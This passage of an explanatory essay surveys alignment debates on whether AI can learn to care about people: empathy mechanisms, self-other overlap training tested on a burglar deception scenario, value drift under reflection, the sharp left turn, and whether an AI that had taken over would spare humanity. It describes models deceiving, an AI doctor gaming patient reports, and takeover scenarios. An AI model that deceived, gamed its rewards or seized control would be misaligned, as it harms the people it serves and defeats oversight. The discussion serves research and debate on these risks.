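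Jacob Cannell, who ran a startup and blogged about neuroscience and AI, went into more detail about the engineering in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). He thought that any capable AI raised among other agents would learn what they wanted, because it would need to predict them. The hard part was connecting this knowledge to the AI's own motives, which is Turner's problem of finding "my family" in a brain. Cannell thought evolution had solved it with crude inborn detectors. A detector tends to be active at the same time as the learned concept of the thing it detects, so the brain can connect the two and then rely on the learned concept, which is better.

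As a shortcut, engineers could train one AI in a simulated world, find the part of it that represents other agents' wishes, and use a copy as the detector in the next AI. The new AI would start out selfish, because it needs some motive for learning before it understands anyone. According to Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, such a selfish AI would predict possible futures, find itself in them, and pick the one in which it has the most power to act. In the altruistic design, other agents gradually take the AI's own place in this calculation.

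Cannell wanted to test the result in simulated fantasy worlds whose inhabitants did not know what a computer was. In one test, an agent that has gained magical powers must choose between dying to bring everyone else back to life and ruling forever at their expense.

Byrnes liked much of this, but in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* he disputed how simple the inborn part is. He guessed that Cannell expected human social instincts to come down to about five separate reactions, while Byrnes expected about 30. Cannell answered that finding and testing them was much of the research he was proposing. The two agreed that a future AI's learning algorithm would probably resemble the brain's, but Byrnes didn't think this made its values likely to be human. He wrote that giving the same brain-like learner a thousand different sets of rewards could produce a thousand wildly different sets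 of desires.

Byrnes also objected to the goal of maximizing people's power to act. People want options so they can eventually use them for things like friendship and fun. An AI that valued only the options might prefer people who never used them, and might replace trust between friends with a very efficient system of contracts. Cannell replied that the AI could aim to empower people up to some date, such as 2048, and not care what they did with the power afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid that particular problem.

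### One extra piece

Kaj Sotala, a longtime writer on LessWrong, thought that much less might need copying. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (February 2023) starts from the fact that people constantly simulate each other. Two people carrying a table across a room each know which end to take without discussing it, and a shopper knows how the cashier expects the conversation to go. On his account, caring adds one thing to this simulation, which is that people find it rewarding when the person they are simulating gets what they want. For example, Sotala has no interest in ball-jointed dolls, but he liked the thought of a friend who collected them finding a new one.

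He wrote this partly to argue against Soares. He agreed that evolution had given people complicated rules about when to be kind and when to be jealous or afraid instead. But he thought that the kindness itself was simple, that an AI wouldn't need the jealousy, and that any AI able to understand what people want from it would already have most of what kindness requires.

The hypothesis requires only that an AI be good at simulating people, not that it be built like a brain. Sotala conceded that people seem to rely on their similarity to one another when they simulate each other. But in 2023 language models were already imitating people decently with a very different architecture. He also mentioned autistic people who had learned to understand others through explicit reasoning, and who sometimes understood them better than people who had never had to try.

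Byrnes's main objection was that nobody knows how to make an AI value what it understands in a way that holds up in new situations. Even if an AI understands the phrase "not killing everyone", for example, engineers still have to make it value that. Sotala answered that a desire to fulfil people's preferences might emerge from training an AI to predict and please them, just as a surprisingly good grasp of language had emerged from training on text. He admitted that he didn't know which combination of architecture and reward would produce it. Byrnes pointed out that even if you found the right simulation inside a network, you still wouldn't know what reward to give.

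Sotala's own post illustrates the difficulty. If one of the people carrying the table is a despot and the other is a servant, the servant takes the longer path. Each has to model the other's wishes to get the table across the room, but they may hate each other. Language models have become much better at working out what people want since 2023, so the first half of the hypothesis has held up well, but the example shows why caring about what people want doesn't follow from understanding it.

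### Spillover

That same month, Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning, went further in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). He argued that empathy needs no extra mechanism, because it begins as a kind of mistake. A brain can't experience every situation before judging whether it is good, so it learns to estimate the reward from its picture of what is happening. My brain's picture of you being hurt overlaps with its picture of me being hurt, because it would be wasteful to learn every concept twice, once for myself and once for others. So if I expect my own injury to feel bad, I will also react badly to yours.

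According to Millidge, to learn kindness as people do, an AI would have to learn an estimate of reward on top of a general picture of the world, as mammals and birds do. Its picture of people would also have to be fairly close to its picture of itself. He saw reasons for hope in the human writing that AIs learn from, but had doubts because an AI runs in a data centre and has no body like ours.

The theory predicts that people feel more for those who resemble them, which fits the finding that people empathize more with closely related species than with distant ones. It also predicts some empathy in nearly all mammals. Millidge cites experiments in which rats refused to press a lever for food if pressing it gave another rat a painful shock. He explains psychopathy as a fault in the estimates themselves, and notes that psychopaths often learn poorly from punishment too.

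Byrnes replied at once in the comments, and at more length in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). He argued that learning would soon remove the spillover. Tofu and feta look alike, but once you have tasted both, liking one doesn't make you like the other. In the same way, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But watching a hug doesn't feel like being hugged, so the baby's brain will learn to treat the two differently.

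The learning rule from the earlier toy calculation shows both sides of this. Suppose the two cues are "there is a hug" and "it is happening to me", the reward for being hugged is 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. When someone else is hugged, only the first cue is present, so the pull of that hug equals the first cue's weight.

| What the learner has met | Weight of "there is a hug" | Weight of "it is happening to me" |
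|---|---|---|
| Only its own hugs, many times | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Then 10 more of its own, each followed by seeing someone else's, with no reward | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| The same, 50 times | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Very many of both, where seeing someone else's brings a reward of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The first row is Millidge's spillover, and the next two are Byrnes's objection. The last row is a commenter's suggestion that a child's own comfort often depends on the people around it being happy, so the spillover keeps being rewarded. Byrnes doubted that this would last into adulthood. He pointed out that he wasn't allowed to drive as a child but started without hesitation once he was old enough, and that teenagers are known for ignoring their parents' feelings while still depending on them. The commenter answered that being nice to people keeps bringing rewards at almost any age.

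Adults still wince when they see someone punched in the stomach, so something must stop the correction in people. Byrnes thinks it is an inborn mechanism that recognizes when a feeling belongs to someone else. Millidge agreed that people often lose some empathy with experience, and that the brain probably has further machinery that controls how it responds to the signal. He now presented spillover as a starting point that training could strengthen, and didn't claim it would make an AI safe.

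A study by psychologists at USC Dornsife gives Millidge some support. Participants came to care more about someone whose joy had been linked to their own rewards, and the effect continued after the rewards stopped. However, the participants already had whatever social drives people are born with, and those drives may have sustained the effect. An AI without those drives might lose the effect as quickly as the toy learner does.

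Even lasting spillover could produce the wrong desire. One commenter pointed out that if I learn from your love of chocolate, I may come to think that it is good for me to eat chocolate, rather than that it is good for you to eat it. If there is only one bar, we will then compete for it.

### Training a model to treat "you" and "me" alike

Engineers can train overlap into a model directly instead of waiting for it to arise. Marc Carauleanu, working with Berg and others, developed a method for doing this, described in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They gave a language model pairs of sentences that were alike except that one was about the model and the other was about someone else. They then adjusted the model to reduce the sum of the squared differences between its internal activity on the two sentences.

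Carauleanu and colleagues then tested whether the model would deceive someone. In the main scenario, a burglar called Bob wants to steal the most expensive item in the house. One room contains a cheap item and another an expensive one, and Bob doesn't know which is which. The model is told that it wants to lose the less valuable item, and it has to recommend a room to Bob. They counted the model as deceptive if it recommended the room with the cheap item.

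| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys | 78 | 100% | 2.7% |

The smallest model did as well as before on general tasks, and the two larger ones did slightly worse. The method also reduced deception by simulated agents in a simple game.

These are large effects from a simple method, but they measure honesty in an odd situation. Most people would lie to a burglar and see nothing wrong with it. A model that directs Bob to the valuables hasn't shown that it cares about him. It may only have become worse at separating his wishes from its own, so that "Bob wants the expensive item" now affects its answer as if the model itself wanted the item.

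Caring for someone requires distinguishing their needs from one's own. A nurse who is allergic to penicillin should still give it to a patient who isn't. Ideally, a machine would respond to the patient's pain as strongly as to its own while keeping track of whose pain it was and what would relieve it. But the training penalizes any difference between the paired sentences, including differences a helper would need.

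Byrnes had grouped Carauleanu's reasoning with Millidge's. His objection applies less directly here, because the overlap comes from deliberate training rather than a mistake the model makes on its own. But it does suggest testing whether the overlap would shrink again, and the deception return, if developers went on to train the model on tasks where telling itself from others brought higher rewards.

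### Sharing a partner's hunger

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested more directly whether understanding others leads to helping them. Their simulated agents each had an internal state, something like an energy level, and earned rewards for keeping it in a healthy range. The agents learned by trial and error in three simple environments. In one kind of task, an agent with food could eat it or pass it to a partner who had no other way to get any.

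Some agents could only see how their partner was doing. For others, the partner's state also affected their own, so a hungry partner made them worse off. Yoshida and Man call this coupling, and only the agents with it learned to help.

Suppose an agent's discomfort is its own shortage of food plus half its partner's, and one meal reduces a shortage by 1. The agent is short by 1 and its partner by 3, so the agent's discomfort is 2.5. Eating the meal would reduce this to 1.5, while giving it away would reduce it only to 2, so the agent eats. Its remaining discomfort comes entirely from its partner's shortage, and giving away the next meal reduces it to 1. If the agent's discomfort didn't depend on its partner's shortage, it would have no reason to give anything. If its partner's shortage counted double instead of half, it would give away the first meal too. This weight is one of Soares's settings,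 how far you adopt another's goals, and here a programmer has to choose it.

The result favours Byrnes over Millidge, since observation plus ordinary learning wasn't enough. It isn't decisive, because agents this simple may never form the rich, shared concepts that Millidge's spillover depends on. It is also compatible with Sotala's hypothesis, in which simulation does nothing until someone adds the extra piece, as Yoshida and Man did by hand.

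It is also unclear whether the coupled agents care about each other in the full sense. Each one feeds its partner because coupling makes the partner's hunger its own problem. These agents could not cut the connection, but a more capable agent might find cutting it easier than sharing its food.

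## Whether learned caring would last as an AI reflects and grows more capable

In the fourth proposition of *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argued that even if training gave an AI some real kindness, it would probably not survive reflection, in which the AI examines and revises its own values. Those values would start out as a jumble of things that happened to correlate with reward, so they would sometimes conflict. A capable AI would notice the conflicts and try to resolve them, and Soares thought its final values would depend heavily on how it did so.

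### An AI that notices its own inconsistency

In one of his examples, an AI notices that it is kind to a smiling person in front of its camera but not to distant people. Humans can likewise care about a child drowning in front of them but not about distant strangers. Some people who notice this inconsistency start giving money to distant strangers, but the AI might resolve it by dropping its kindness altogether.

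The earlier toy calculation shows why either outcome is possible. In it, a needy child in view had a pull of 1 and an equally needy child out of view had a pull of 0.5. A learner who finds this inconsistent could raise the second number to 1, lower the first to 0.5, or set both to 0. All three changes remove the inconsistency, so the choice among them depends on something else in the learner.

Another AI that Soares imagines is kind when it thinks about particular people but ruthless when it thinks abstractly about game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. On reflection, it might decide that the game theory is right and replace its kindness with other ways of getting people to cooperate, none of which treat anyone's welfare as an end in itself.

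Soares also described a person who loves sneering at the other side but has a slight doubt about it. Over time the doubt overrides the pleasure, even though the pleasure is much stronger. So a value's strength today is a poor guide to whether it will last, and a faint preference for something else could override an AI's strong kindness.

Soares admitted that all his specific examples were implausible. His general point was that small differences in how a mind reflects can greatly change what it does. He cited people who read a few philosophy books and commit themselves to nihilism or religion. But plenty of people read the same books and go on living much as before, and the person who gave up sneering became kinder through reflection. A commenter replied that the argument depends on how sensitive the outcome is to such differences, and asked Soares to defend his claim about that directly.

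### Values that protect themselves

Shard theorists answer that an AI would judge any plan to change its values by the values it already has. A mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to them, even if it also made her happier. The reviewer of the shard theory posts who replied to Soares similarly argued that an AI that already values altruism for its own sake, and endorses doing so, will try to avoid settling its values in any way that it expects to remove or corrupt its altruism.

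The reviewer agreed with Soares about an earlier stage, when an AI has partly taken on a value but doesn't yet endorse it. At that stage, it is probably hard to get the value to influence the AI's reflection enough to become permanent. Turner had listed this as an open problem for his diamond-making AI, because other shards might remove the diamond shard.

Shard theory itself makes the problem harder, because it implies that a shard is active mainly in situations like those in which it was rewarded. The mother refuses the pill because thinking about it brings her children to mind. An AI revising its own rules might not be thinking about anyone. If its kindness has a strength of 5 when a person is in view but only 0.5 when it is revising rules, a preference for consistency with a strength of 1 will outweigh the kindness during the revision. Kindness can prevent its own removal only if it is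 active when the AI considers removing it.

Byrnes strongly agreed that things could go wrong during reflection. Another commenter suggested keeping the AI in a secure environment where it couldn't modify itself, and having people check any improvements it proposed. This would stop it from deleting its kindness outright. The commenter was less confident about an AI that settled philosophical questions differently from people and so never extended its kindness to abstract plans, since this could happen without any change to its code.

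### The dog lover and the spider lover

Pope's example of a value that lasts is the love of dogs in a person who gains great power. You would expect this person to use some of that power to give dogs better lives, since people don't usually stop loving dogs when they get rich.

The example assumes that the person wants dogs to do well, and doesn't just enjoy how they look or behave. Dog breeders already have some of this power, and people who sincerely love dogs have bred pugs that struggle to breathe. With much greater power, a small difference between loving dogs and loving a certain kind of face could matter a lot more. The example also assumes that gaining power doesn't change how the person thinks, whereas Soares was worried about a mind that revises itself.

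Turner's example of swapped rewards more directly addresses how sensitive a mind's values are to changes in its rewards. If he was right that a version of you who loves spiders would mostly get along with a version who loves small furry animals, changing one reward needn't ruin everything else a mind cares about.

However, Turner changed only one reward and kept the rest of the person human. Both versions still have ordinary social drives, and they learn and resolve their conflicts in the same way. They also seem about equally powerful, so each has a practical reason to compromise. The result would also depend on which rewards you swapped. If you swapped the reactions to a friend's joy and a friend's pain, the two versions would probably not get along at all.

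A test of Soares's proposition would have to keep the rewards fixed and change how the person reflects. Suppose two people start with identical feelings, but one resolves conflicts between feelings by compromise while the other always drops the weaker feeling. After enough conflicts, the two people might have little in common. Neither Pope's example nor Turner's includes anyone like the second person.

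### The sharp left turn

Reflection might change an AI's values even if its abilities stayed the same. Soares and Yudkowsky also expected abilities to grow suddenly, in what Soares called a sharp left turn, a jump in an AI's abilities during which its trained good behaviour fails to carry over. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training gives an AI both abilities and good behaviour, and developers check both in situations they can supervise.
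2. At some point the AI acquires ways of thinking that work in many fields at once, and its abilities jump.
3. Its abilities carry over to new situations because the world corrects mistakes. A bridge built on bad physics falls down.
4. Nothing corrects its values in the same way. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare can build excellent bridges.
5. Its good behaviour therefore fails just when it has become too capable for people to correct.

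Human history was the main example. Natural selection shaped people over a very long time, and then within a few thousand years they built cities, went to the moon and invented contraception.

### Why human abilities rose so suddenly

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the jump in human capabilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks. In most species, each generation learns a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when that generation dies, and the next inherits little beyond slightly different genes. Humans began to pass on some of their knowledge through culture, so their children could build on it.

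Pope estimated that culture changes about 100,000 times faster than genes, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one. The estimate treats both kinds of update as equally informative, though Pope thought brain updates were probably better.

On this account, human brains had been learning quickly all along, rather than suddenly becoming far better at it, and culture stopped most of what they learned from being lost. AI developers never created comparable waste, because they put most of their computing into training one large model instead of training millions of tiny ones and deleting each in turn.

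Developers often train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses much more computing than the one before. If each used ten times as much, reusing all the computing from every earlier model would add only about 11% to the latest model's total, which is a useful gain but tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

Pope also argued, against the usual reading, that modern humans' use of contraception doesn't show what one trained mind will do when its circumstances change. People sometimes describe ancestral humans as an AI in training and modern humans as the same AI after release. But the brain of a woman born in Leeds in 1990 learned from scratch in Leeds, so she and her distant ancestor on the savannah are two separate training runs with different experiences.

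This supports Pope's case for studying childhood. But he wrote in a footnote that he didn't think learning within a lifetime was especially informative about AI either, only that it easily cleared the "stupidly low bar" of being more informative than evolution.

### What would have to happen again

According to Pope, an AI developer would have to do three things to repeat the human jump for the same reasons:

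1. Deliberately create a learner inside the training process whose own training signal makes no mention of human values.
2. Give that inner learner billions of times more optimization than the outer process that is supposed to shape it.
3. Let the inner learner run without supervision, limits or intervention.

In humans, the brain was the inner learner and natural selection was the outer process. Pope compared evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from those explosions, because none of them would use landmines as hubcaps.

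The post won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. This prompted Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, to publish *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* in October 2023. He thought the conditions were much too strict. In his view, an inner learner would be just as dangerous if developers created it by accident, and it would only need to become good enough at the relevant things that the outer process could no longer control it, which wouldn't require an advantage of billions to one.

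A defender of Pope replied in the comments that the exact ratio didn't matter as long as trainers could still correct the AI in time. That brings the two sides closer, because both now care about whether correction can keep up. Pope's ratio shows that evolution could not have kept up with culture, but not how far ahead an AI would have to get before its developers fell behind too.

Mowshowitz also thought that evolution had supervised people more than Pope claimed. Cultures that discouraged having children, such as monastic ones, stayed small for that reason. This control has weakened as cultures have begun to change faster. If he is right, supervision that once worked can fail when the learner changes faster than the supervisor can respond.

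Mowshowitz accepted the distinction about separate training runs but didn't find it reassuring. If people's values depend so much on the details of their upbringing, an AI's values may also depend on the details of its training. Developers keep training more capable systems with new data and methods, so the kindness of one system wouldn't guarantee the kindness of the next.

### Whether evolution is no evidence or weak evidence

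Mowshowitz's simplest objection was to the words "no evidence". He argued that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, optimists would surely have counted that as good news. So the opposite history has to count as bad news, at least a little.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that sudden jumps are a general feature of growing intelligence. If they are, humans had a 90% chance of making one. If they aren't, the arrival of culture still gave humans an 80% chance. Learning that humans did make such a jump should then raise the estimate only to about 53%. For Pope to be strictly right that the estimate shouldn't change at all, culture must have made the jump equally likely either way. But if his explanation is even mostly right, the evidence from evolution is weak.

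Another critic doubted that anyone understands the human jump well enough to say what caused it. Animals already pass on some learning, for instance when the young imitate their parents. Passing on more would have been so useful that the critic found it odd that this ability didn't evolve sooner. The critic suggested that perhaps the decisive change was that ideas began to spread and compete on their own. Pope's argument has the form "if we understand the cause, and the cause doesn't apply to AI, we can ignore the example", so doubt about the cause weakens its conclusion.

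### Two other routes to a jump

Pope didn't rule out a rapid rise in AI abilities, which could happen if AIs sped up AI research or sought out new data to train themselves on. Mowshowitz thought both routes closely resembled human culture, in which people work out how to teach others and prepare lessons for their children. He also expected AIs doing AI research to speed up progress by orders of magnitude once many copies of an AI could each work as well as a human researcher.

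Pope expected a smaller jump in AI's ability than culture had produced in humans, with time to run experiments during it. He also expected methods for making AI behave well to keep working. He listed eight such methods and eleven recent advances in ability, and didn't expect a catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers still works after engineers find a more efficient way to use computing power. The main exception was any method that depends on reading a network's internal structure, because a new design could make the old tools useless.

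Mowshowitz replied that this ignored the reason for the worry, which is that methods working on today's systems might all fail together on much more capable ones. The 88 successes, all at roughly one level of ability, provide little evidence about whether that would happen. Pope had recommended testing the pairs, and finding conflicts would have been bad news, so finding none is some good news, though less than if the tests had covered a wide range of abilities.

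Pope considered the second route riskier because he thought current models get their values mostly from their data. If a model helps write its successor's data, a slight shift in what it cares about could pass into the next model and grow from there. This part of his account most resembles culture, and it is also where learned caring seems most likely to drift.

### Learning without a teacher

According to Mowshowitz's response, Byrnes had made a different objection in the comments on Pope's post. He pointed out that the language models of 2023 couldn't learn autonomously, unlike people or AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. He expected language models to gain this ability at some point.

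Byrnes developed the point in January 2025 in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute. He argued that people can come up with an idea, check whether it is consistent, and build on it, and that they can keep doing this long after they have surpassed their teachers. An AI that learned in this way would soon be thinking about things that no human example had covered. Byrnes didn't consider evolution a great comparison, but he thought this worry was real without it.

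By then, developers had begun training language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answered. A reader of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether very long chains on hard problems now met Pope's three conditions. A favourable reviewer of the post answered that they didn't, because the trainer can adjust the model in response to its reasoning, whereas evolution can't act directly on an animal's experiences. The reviewer added that the model doesn't start from nothing each time, so it keeps whatever it has learned about human values.

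| Pope's condition | The human brain | A model that reasons at length |
|---|---|---|
| The inner learner's signal leaves out what the outer process is after | Yes: its rewards make no mention of genetic fitness | Partly: the reward may be only for a right answer, but the model already has concepts of human values |
| Billions of inner steps for each outer one | Yes: about 1.2 billion | No: a chain of 100,000 steps is still 10,000 times short of a billion |
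| No supervision of the inner learner | Yes: evolution doesn't step in when a child comes to want the wrong thing | It depends on whether trainers look at the reasoning or only at the answer |

A model's weights stay fixed while it reasons, so a step of reasoning isn't quite the same as an update in a brain. When the chain of reasoning ends, its contents disappear unless somebody saves them or trains a model on them. An AI that kept notes and passed them to its successors would be much closer to having a culture.

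The reviewer also expected developers to move away from reasoning in readable English, since human language is unlikely to be the best format for every problem. That would make supervision harder and bring the third condition closer to being met, so the answer to the reader could change even if nobody set out to repeat what went wrong in evolution.

### Eight billion people

In October 2023 Jacob Cannell defended the optimists in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Pope had argued that human evolution was irrelevant, but Cannell treated it as evidence that alignment can survive a huge jump in ability. He measured evolution's success roughly by the number of copies of human genes. If a typical species of great ape scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. People have multiplied even though contraception is at least 5,000 years old.

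Cannell compared Soares to an engineer who criticizes one part of a design and ignores how well the whole works. Evolution gave people several overlapping motives for having children, though it never made most of them want to spread their genes. It also kept adjusting these motives as human intelligence grew. He thought this was why the jump in intelligence turned out so well.

Critics replied that evolution selects for genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not for population size, and one of them used an imaginary gene to show that the two can conflict. Suppose there are 1,000 animals, each of which would normally just replace itself. A new gene gives its carriers 1% more offspring, but every copy of the gene lowers everyone's offspring by 0.002%. Carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads. Once all 1,000 animals have it, they gain 1% but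 lose 2%, so the population shrinks until about 500 are left.

Cannell answered that selection also acts on whole groups, and that the exact measure didn't matter as long as humans didn't fail by it. He has a point about extinction, since an intelligent species that stopped reproducing would have failed by almost any measure, and humans haven't stopped. But his opponents worried about more than extinction. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argued that people regularly trade fitness for other things they want. He added that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good.

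The size of the human population can't show whether an AI still cares about people, and neither can its total body mass. One of Cannell's defenders suggested measuring a species' success by total body mass, and conceded that cattle would then beat humans because people breed them for food. No one would want an AI to treat people the way people treat cattle, even if it made them just as numerous.

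Birth rates are also a weaker example than total population. A commenter put the world average at 2.3 children per woman, just above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population steady, with many rich countries below that level. The commenter expected selection to correct low birth rates, as groups that have more children replace those that have fewer. Another replied that the people with the most freedom to choose are having fewer children, and that culture now changes much faster than genes can respond.

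Both could be right, since evolution can take many generations to make a correction. Developers may have far less time, and Wei Dai's worry about a single catastrophic training run applies here too. Cannell's example gives some reason to keep training an AI's values as its abilities grow, but it provides little evidence about whether those values would last without that training.

### Whether values or abilities carry further

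Some optimists make the stronger claim that good values carry over to new situations better than abilities do. Pope argued in his April 2023 post that alignment would probably generalize well, and he expanded on the argument in his AXRP interview that June.

One reason is that judging a result is often easier than producing it. A nurse who hears about a new drug has to learn what it does, but she already knows what it means for a patient to recover. Likewise, an AI needs data from an unfamiliar field to become competent in it, as Pope argued, but it may already know which results people would welcome. Human writing contains judgements about a huge range of situations, including many that nobody has been in.

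This reverses the third and fourth steps of the argument for a sharp left turn, but the two sides are partly talking about different things. Knowing what people would welcome is an ability, so it should improve along with the AI's other abilities. But Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that the AI would still want what people would welcome.

Greater ability also lets an AI achieve one outcome without another that used to accompany it. Suppose an AI doctor learned from cases in which patients who recovered also said they felt better. While it is only moderately skilled, curing people is the best way to get good reports, so it hardly matters whether it wants recovery or good reports. Once it can design a drug that makes patients say they feel wonderful while they get sicker, a doctor that wants good reports has a reason to use it. Its values haven't changed, but its training cases never showed which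 of the two it wanted.

Researchers could test this by giving several AIs of different abilities the same training to care about people. They would then improve each AI's skill at difficult tasks, with no further training in caring, and put it in situations unlike any it had met. Some of those situations should offer a new way to look helpful without helping. Soares's view would gain support if harmful choices became more common as skill increased. The results would support Pope if the more skilled AIs kept choosing what was good for people, and did so more reliably than they solved unfamiliar problems.

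The AIs would also have to believe that their choices were real, since an AI that recognized a test could behave well just for the test. Mowshowitz is right that success at one level of ability doesn't guarantee success at the next, so the trend across levels would be more informative than any single result.

Testing whether caring survives reflection would require a separate experiment. Researchers could show an AI an inconsistency in its own kindness, such as its neglect of people it can't see, and let it rewrite the instructions for its successor. They could repeat this over many rounds, with different methods of resolving conflicts. If kindness spread to the unseen people under nearly all the methods, Soares's fourth proposition would look much less likely. If small changes of method led some AIs to extend their kindness and others to delete it, the experiment would show the sensitivity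 that Soares had illustrated only with imagined examples.

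## Whether a small amount of caring would be enough

An AI that cared about people only slightly might still spare them if it had to give up almost nothing to do so. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, defended this weaker claim in 2023, in comments on two of Soares's posts. He objected when Soares and Yudkowsky spoke as if an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought that allowing one would probably be a mistake even without those deaths.

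### The price of sparing people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that an AI with no interest in people would kill them as a side effect. For example, it might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, and Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to get rid of people before they built a rival AI.

Christiano replied that Soares should estimate how much the AI would gain. He guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and humanity would happily pay more than that to treat fictional characters well. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for people to fare well or badly would matter more to the AI than the resources.

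To see what these fractions mean for sunlight, we can calculate Earth's share of it, which is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius. At Earth's distance *d*, the Sun's light covers a sphere of area 4π*d*², so Earth's share is (*R*/2*d*)², with a radius of 6,370 km and a distance of 150 million km.

| Share of the Sun's output left for people | Compared with the sunlight Earth gets now |
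|---|---|
| One millionth | About 2,200 times as much |
| One billionth | About 2.2 times as much |
| One trillionth | About 0.2% as much |

A billionth of the Sun's output would be more than enough to keep Earth as it is. With only a trillionth, the oceans would freeze, but people might survive in artificial habitats, because that is still hundreds of times the power that eight billion human bodies run on. Christiano also thought that nobody would have to die if the AI devoted a billionth of its resources to kindness. At a trillionth, he thought it might matter whether the AI kept people alive or only stored records of their brains.

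Sparing humanity would require an AI to give up time as well as sunlight. Christiano thought that runaway industrial growth was more likely than a Dyson sphere to make Earth unlivable, and guessed that avoiding this would delay an AI by about a month. That delay would matter little to an AI with no rivals. But if two AIs were racing, each doubling its factories every month, and only one waited a month for people's sake, it would end up with half as many factories as its rival. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, so his estimate that sparing people would take little sacrifice applies mainly to an AI that has already won.

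Carl Shulman, a researcher who agreed with Christiano, responded to the worry that people might build a rival AI. He argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that this would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

### Why an AI might be slightly kind

Christiano used "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures exist. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he argued that people have a little of this kindness even toward cows, which counts against the idea that people are kind only to those with similar power. People kill cows for meat, but they wouldn't kill them for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thought humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting weak creatures.

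Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they are at least slightly kind. Christiano thought it strange to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind. One example isn't much evidence, but he considered it better than guesses about which kinds of mind are common among all possible minds.

Yudkowsky had argued that human kindness depends on many accidents, and Christiano thought that a long list of them supported his own case. If ten features encourage kindness and another mind has a 50% chance of having each one, the chance that this mind is slightly kind is 99.9% if any single feature is enough to produce a trace of kindness, but 0.1% if all ten are needed. Christiano thought each feature on Yudkowsky's list contributed separately, and complained that Yudkowsky had given no argument that human settings were unusually favourable.

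AI training might encourage kindness in its own ways, because models learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for at least appearing kind. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), Christiano suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they get. He expected that breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction would work across the present range of human behaviour. He thought that if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it might fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

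Christiano didn't think training would make an AI kind by default. In the same post, he agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI learns how the world works more reliably than it learns to be nice in general. He also found one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling: evolution mostly shaped people before they were clever enough to see when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano accepted that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its training included enough cases where kindness was a serious handicap.

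### Kind to whom, and in what way

Soares granted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he thought few ways of satisfying preferences would qualify. An AI might grant every wish that fits within a budget, and only the most careful people would survive. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should ever grow up. A person might also agree to a hundred small changes, one at a time, and end up as someone she would never have agreed to become.

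Soares also doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 for all the world's fish to get what they want, but he wouldn't if the same $5 could instead help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. The low price doesn't protect the fish as they are now, because Soares can get something he likes better for the same money. Similarly, an AI that had set aside a millionth of the Sun's output for people could use it for improved people instead.

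Christiano answered that most people who tried to help a creature and found that it hated the help would try something else. Respecting others' preferences usually includes leaving them some control over their own lives. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of what people would want on reflection to know that they don't want it to kill them. This is a good reply to the example of the wishes, since an AI could ask people whether they wanted such dangerous gifts. It is weaker against the example of the fish, because a helper who prefers different fish may not care much whether the current fish object.

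Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that this sort of kindness would survive reflection even in people. He thought he might eventually stop giving special consideration to creatures just because they were already alive. He expected an AI to direct its kindness at an idealized version of a human that current humans wouldn't match. Christiano replied that this was really a prediction about human nature, and that he didn't believe people would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had long enough to think.

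Both sides made concessions. Soares wrote that the conversation had moved him somewhat toward thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them rather than kill them. He also wasn't sure he would go above 90% confidence in his view. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about people in a way that conflicted with what they wanted. He objected only to predictions that assumed it would be indifferent to them.

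Another commenter found slight caring more frightening than indifference. If an AI can pick up a trillionth of human kindness, it might also pick up a trillionth of the human enjoyment of an enemy's suffering. The commenter thought death might be preferable to whatever such an AI decided to do with people. Christiano's arithmetic does not reduce this worry, because cruelty would require just as few resources as kindness.

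### Seventy-seven dollars

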